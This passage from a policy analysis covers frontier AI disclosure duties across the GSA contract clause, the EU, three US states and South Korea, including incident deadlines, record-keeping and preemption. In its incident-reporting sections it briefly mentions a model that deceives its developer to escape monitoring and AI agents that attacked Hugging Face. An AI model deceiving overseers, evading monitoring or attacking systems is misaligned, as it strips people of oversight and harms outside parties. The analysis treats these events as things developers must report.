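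The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, has since gone further. Letson, Fuentes and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight warned in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (2026) that the first draft of the clause, from March, would impose "substantial and wide-ranging obligations". After industry objected, GSA added a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties in its June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA revised the text again before issuing it, so a supplier should check the wording in its own contract before relying on that exception.

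The final clause took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", so it operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause omits most of the earlier wording about unbiased AI and instead requires suppliers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. The government can also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of a model at any time.

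Zava describes several other rights that private customers might copy:

- **Notice of changes.** The supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. The period starts when the supplier identifies the change, so the agency may already be using the altered model.
- **Time to test.** The supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try a replacement alongside the old model, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
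- **Proof of deletion.** At the end of the contract, the supplier must delete government data, including backups and any model weights fine-tuned on it, and document that it has done so.
- **A record of what an agent did.** The supplier must provide a summary of recorded actions and sources, so far as the system records them. The clause states that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

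For a developer with trade secrets, testing is better than providing the items in the second column of M-26-04, because an agency can learn how the product behaves without seeing the system prompt. Similarly, a summary of an agent's actions is much less useful for distillation than its full reasoning trace.

The agency also has secrets. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause defines "Government Usage Context" as records that reveal how the government works or support conclusions about its nonpublic activities. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one country's ports could reveal a military plan. Customer confidentiality may be one reason developers publish so little about how people use their models.

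The clause overrides a supplier's standard terms where they conflict, so suppliers that restrict how customers use their models have reason to read it carefully. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the first draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" over such restrictions.

### Whether transparency wins business

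Developers have to disclose some information before these customers will consider them. Filipsson, a consultant who advises on AI purchases, calls independent security testing a critical requirement for most large companies' compliance programmes. Such consultants have an interest in saying so, but the leading developers evidently agree, since they pay for the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports, so having one gives neither an advantage over the other.

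Evidence that customers reward anything beyond this is weak and indirect. The companies in the 2025 transparency index that sell mainly to businesses were unusually open, but there were only four of them, and the index cannot show whether openness brought them customers or they were open for other reasons.

However, big regulated companies will buy a model without a public account of its training data. OpenAI displays Morgan Stanley, Amgen and Moderna on its portal even though it fell in the index, and Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly despite its middling rank. Such customers may have seen more in private, which the index does not measure.

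The GSA clause does reward openness slightly. Will reports that main contractors need not pass its foreign-control requirements down to models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. Models with only public weights do not qualify. Few developers will benefit, since open releases rarely include the training data.

Federal purchasing could provide better evidence. Vought lets agencies use suppliers' disclosures to compare bids if the agencies announce this in advance. Researchers could then use the scores to check whether the better-documented model won when price and performance were similar. A private company could do the same with the bids it lost.

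Even if customers reward transparency, they will mostly pay for the kind that protects them. A hospital is harmed if its records leak, so it asks how data is deleted and who can access it. If the same model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer. The hospital therefore has little reason to pay more for a developer that publishes its model's score on virology tests, and a safety-focused developer that wants its rivals to publish their scores cannot expect customers to pressure them into it.

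## Running one disclosure programme under several countries' laws

Once a developer publishes a trade secret in one country, the secret is lost everywhere. A competitor in California or Shanghai can read the training-data summary that OpenAI wrote for the EU. The broadest public disclosure duty a developer faces therefore limits what it can keep from its rivals. Confidential filings can differ between jurisdictions. For example, the EU's AI Office can hold a description of a model's architecture that no American state has requested.

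A developer gains little secrecy by writing a vaguer public document for a more lenient government. New York requires more detail in a safety framework than California does, so a company that operates in both might as well publish one framework that meets New York's requirements. A company that has published the EU's training-data summary would struggle to convince an American court that the same facts are secret. It does have some control over timing, because if it launches in the United States three months before Europe, it normally doesn't owe the EU summary until the European launch.

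### A release in five jurisdictions

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and releases it on 1 March 2027 in the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. The model's training computation is 30 times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and three times the American states' threshold. The developer's revenue is four times the states' revenue threshold, so it faces their heavier duties. Assume also that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and that the model meets South Korea's risk criteria as well as its computation threshold.

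| | Before release | At release | Each quarter | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | To the AI Office: notice that the model will pass the threshold, and the full safety framework | To the AI Office: the full model report. To the public: a training-data summary and, where necessary, summaries of the framework and report. To downstream providers: information on using the model | – | To the AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate: a first report in 2 to 15 days |
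| **California** | To the public: the safety framework | To the public: a model report and a training-data summary | To the Office of Emergency Services: a summary of risks from internal use | To the same office: a report in 15 days |
| **New York** | To the Department of Financial Services: an ownership statement. To the public: the safety framework | To the public: a model report | To the same department: a summary of risks from internal use | To the same department: a report in 72 hours |
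| **Illinois** | To the emergency management agency: an ownership statement | To the public: a model report with machine-readable risk summaries | To the same agency: a summary of risks from internal use | To the agency and the Attorney General: a report in 72 hours |
| **South Korea** | To the science ministry: the name of a local representative, if the company needs one | To users: notice that the service uses AI, and labels on realistic synthetic content | – | To the ministry: incident handling, as part of the results of its safety measures |

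According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, each of the three state laws covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state. The developer would therefore face the same state duties if it were based in Paris.

A developer can reuse the same public documents under several laws instead of writing five separate sets. One system card can serve as the model report in California, New York and Illinois, and the developer can draw its EU summaries from the same text. For training data, it can post the EU form and add answers to the questions that only California asks, such as when it first used the data. Illinois won't require a safety framework or an audit until 2028, but the delay protects no secrets if the developer has already published its framework for New York.

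The first deadline is 1 January 2027, two months before the release. Companies must register with New York State by then, and registration opened in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current ownership statement.

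### Incident deadlines

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. The enacted text published by the Illinois General Assembly also allows 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, although CSIS lists 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

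The EU's Code sets the deadline for reporting a serious incident by the type of harm. According to CSIS, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

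Suppose that at 9 am on Monday 3 May 2027 the developer discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights. At 9 am on Thursday it learns that they used the copy to take over a factory robot, which injured a worker.

| Report | What starts the period | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the police, if the intruders could still seriously hurt someone | The discovery on Thursday | Friday 7 May, 9 am |
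| AI Office, about the theft | The discovery on Monday | Saturday 8 May |
| New York and Illinois | The discovery on Thursday | Sunday 9 May, 9 am |
| California, and the AI Office about the injury | The discovery on Thursday | Friday 21 May |
| First update to the AI Office | The first EU report, if sent on 8 May | Saturday 5 June |

The EU report is due before New York's, even though the EU allows five days and New York only 72 hours, because the state laws count stolen weights as an incident only once somebody has died or been hurt. If the robot had injured nobody, the three states would probably have received no report, even though criminals had a copy of a frontier model.

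### One record for every filing

The developer can meet all these deadlines with one internal record, opened on Monday morning. Staff add each fact as they learn it, along with the time, the source and who may see it.

A state report needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use. The Future of Life Institute's list for the EU is much longer and includes a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action. Most of the state report is therefore already in the EU one. The developer should still write a separate report for the states, because officials there could pass on details from the EU report that their laws don't require.

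The developer can record its tests in the same way. The record of the virology test from earlier sections would contain the questions, the grading method, the scores, the threshold and the decision to add safeguards. The developer gives the AI Office the full assessment, publishes the scores and the decision in its system card, and sends the results to the Korean ministry. It shows the questions only to an evaluator or auditor. Staff copy the score from the same entry for every filing, so the scores are unlikely to differ by accident.

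Keeping such a record from the start also preserves evidence. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the European Commission warns in its draft guidance that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered or overwritten before anyone looks for it. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that the guidance covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty on developers of systemic-risk models. The developer can still keep this kind of record for systemic-risk models, but should not rely on the Commission's assurance about wrongdoing when reporting incidents that involve them.

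### Where one record is not enough

The American states' laws define catastrophic risk by mass casualties or very large property damage, while the EU's list of serious incidents also includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment. If a political group used the model to manipulate voters on a large scale, the developer might have to tell the AI Office but none of the states.

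A report can also be due in the states but not in the EU. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, a state report can be due before anyone is harmed. It is less clear whether the same behaviour is a serious incident in the EU. California's SB 53 itself contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights that damages only property meets the definition in its whistleblower rules but not the one in its reporting rules. The developer should therefore record any event that might meet any of the definitions, then decide separately under each law whether to report it, giving reasons.

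Reports made in good faith can also contradict one another. The developer might tell New York on 9 May that the intruders took one model, then learn by June that they took two and report that to the AI Office. The states allow amended reports but don't require them. The developer should still amend its earlier reports, because an official who compares the two versions may otherwise suspect deceit. Each report should also state the time up to which its facts are correct.

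Contradictions are less excusable when a company changes its argument to suit the audience. For example, a developer might tell South Korean regulators that its model is not risky enough for the extra duties while warning the EU's AI Office about the model's biological abilities. One senior person should read every filing before it goes out, including those prepared by outside lawyers in each country.

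Record-keeping periods differ as well. The dates below assume that the developer withdraws the model on 1 March 2030.

| What the developer keeps | For how long | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Text redacted from documents published under the three state laws | Five years | March 2032, for documents published at release |
| Unredacted Illinois audit report | While the model is deployed, plus five years | March 2035 |
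| EU model documentation | Ten years after the model goes on the market | March 2037 |

If the model stays in use beyond March 2032, the Illinois period becomes the longest. Under the Illinois act, the period depends on how long "a frontier model" is deployed, and a strict official could read that phrase as any frontier model the company offers.

A developer would be unwise to keep everything for the longest period, even though that would be simple. Under EU data protection law, companies may not keep personal data longer than they need it, and incident logs may contain users' conversations. Old files can also be stolen or demanded in a lawsuit. The developer could keep its findings for ten years and delete the personal data behind them much sooner, unless an investigation or lawsuit requires it to keep the data.

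### Who else may read a confidential filing

Confidential filings pose a similar problem to publication, because the state with the loosest sharing rules can determine who sees the information. Unlike California and Illinois, New York expressly allows its office to share the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. They may go to "other governmental entities", a phrase not limited to New York or even to the United States.

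New York's public-records exemption does not bind other states that receive a report from New York. If New York sent a summary to Texas, a journalist or competitor could request it under Texas law, and the developer would have to rely on Texas's exemptions. Even California's exemption refers to reports filed under SB 53, so it might not cover a copy that came from New York.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. New York's AI office is part of its financial regulator, and states already use shared systems to supervise companies that operate in many states, such as mortgage lenders. If the developer's quarterly summary described an unreleased model that had evaded monitoring, New York could share the summary over a secure channel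 with officials in a state that has no frontier AI law.

Narayan argues for sharing because of the risks of internal use. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a research model the company had never released. Officials in other states could not have learned about such a model from a public system card. New York's statute seems to let its office share this kind of information without a new law.

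More readers would also mean more chances of a leak. As an illustration, if each government holding a report has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three governments and 39% with 50. A secure platform would lower the risk from each reader, but the recipients in California and Illinois are emergency agencies, so rules written for financial regulators may not cover them. New York should share reports on a view-only basis with named officials, and only after the receiving state confirms that its public-records law protects the reports. Until those terms are in place, a developer should write its New York summary assuming that officials elsewhere will read it.

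### When American law forbids what EU law demands

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the developer can honour the secrecy terms of a defence contract.

Restrictions on who may use a model are harder to reconcile. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It is unclear whether the directive still applies. CSIS's analysis ends in June, and Anthropic's release of a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, in November doesn't show whether the government withdrew the directive or only narrowed it. A developer should get the current terms in writing before it gives a foreign evaluator access.

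If Europeans could not use a model at all, the developer could hardly sell it in the EU, and most of the AI Act's duties would not arise. But if the model was already on sale there, the AI Office could demand access to the weights for an evaluation while American law forbade the developer to give it. If it refused, the developer in the example could face a fine of up to $60 million, or 3% of its turnover. The Code's national security exception would not help, because it covers redactions to the model report, not access to the model itself.

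The developer could ask the US government to license access for named EU officials. The Commission could also appoint an outside expert who is a US citizen and works on the developer's premises. Or the American testing centre, CAISI, could put the Commission's questions to the model and send back the scores, though the Commission would have to trust another government's testers. A licence is the best option because EU officials could examine the model directly. The US government should include an exception for foreign regulators in any future restriction, since the developer cannot create one itself.

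### Attempts to override the state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and for a Commerce Department list of "onerous" ones, according to Best Law Firms' *Federal Push for Uniform AI Rules Collides with New York’s Rewrite*. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard and raised the possibility of withholding some broadband funds from states with conflicting laws.

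An executive order cannot repeal a state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to treat California's and New York's requirements as fully in force, because overriding them would take further agency action or a court case. After the order, New York still signed its final text and Illinois still enacted its own law.

Congress can preempt, or override, state law. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording clearly puts SB 53 at risk, and it might also cover AB 2013, because a model's training data is part of its development.

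The third attempt came from Anthropic. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Because the company had supported California's law and its bill could have displaced laws of that kind, critics have a fair reason to read the revised version closely.

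Congress has passed neither proposal, so the state laws remain in force, but they already allow for a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each state can recognise federal requirements at least as strict as its own. A developer may then choose to follow those instead, but breaking them would also break state law. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports, and New York still requires a copy of each one. Illinois would accept a federal standard for more of its duties, but only if that standard requires independent audits.

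Morrison Foerster thinks these clauses make implied preemption less likely. Courts sometimes infer that Congress meant to displace a state law because it conflicts with federal law, but a developer that can satisfy both laws by following the federal rule has a weaker argument that they conflict. The clauses would not protect state laws if Congress expressly overrode them.

### One federal standard or several state laws

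Supporters of a federal standard object mainly to duplication. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argued that New York's law would add friction and move the country away from a national approach. New York has since aligned its text more closely with California's, so the developer in the example can reuse nearly all its work, but it still has to file two ownership statements and three quarterly summaries, and meet two different incident deadlines. California and Illinois seem to recognise the problem of duplication, because both forbid their own cities to regulate frontier developers separately.

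Protecting trade secrets is a better argument for a federal standard. If developers sent their confidential summaries to one federal office instead of to three states, no state would have a copy that it could forward under its own rules. The office could also hire specialists whom a state emergency agency would struggle to attract.

Defenders of the state laws reply that there is no federal law to replace them. When he signed the Illinois act, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. CSIS argues that the states' experiments should inform a federal law instead of being treated as an obstacle. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also supports the states' general approach, calling mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology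 that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The state laws could still diverge. A proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). New York's office could also use its existing rule-making power to require developers to send it their safety frameworks (text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). If other states add their own audit requirements, the case for a single standard will be much stronger.

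Congress should therefore replace the state laws only with duties at least as strong, including prompt incident reports and a ban on misleading statements. Freezing state laws for three years while imposing weaker federal duties would remove requirements that developers can already meet at modest cost. It would also make a safety-focused developer less sure that its rivals must publish what it publishes. Even a strong federal law would not let the developer in the example keep much more secret from competitors, because the EU would still require it to publish its training-data summary.
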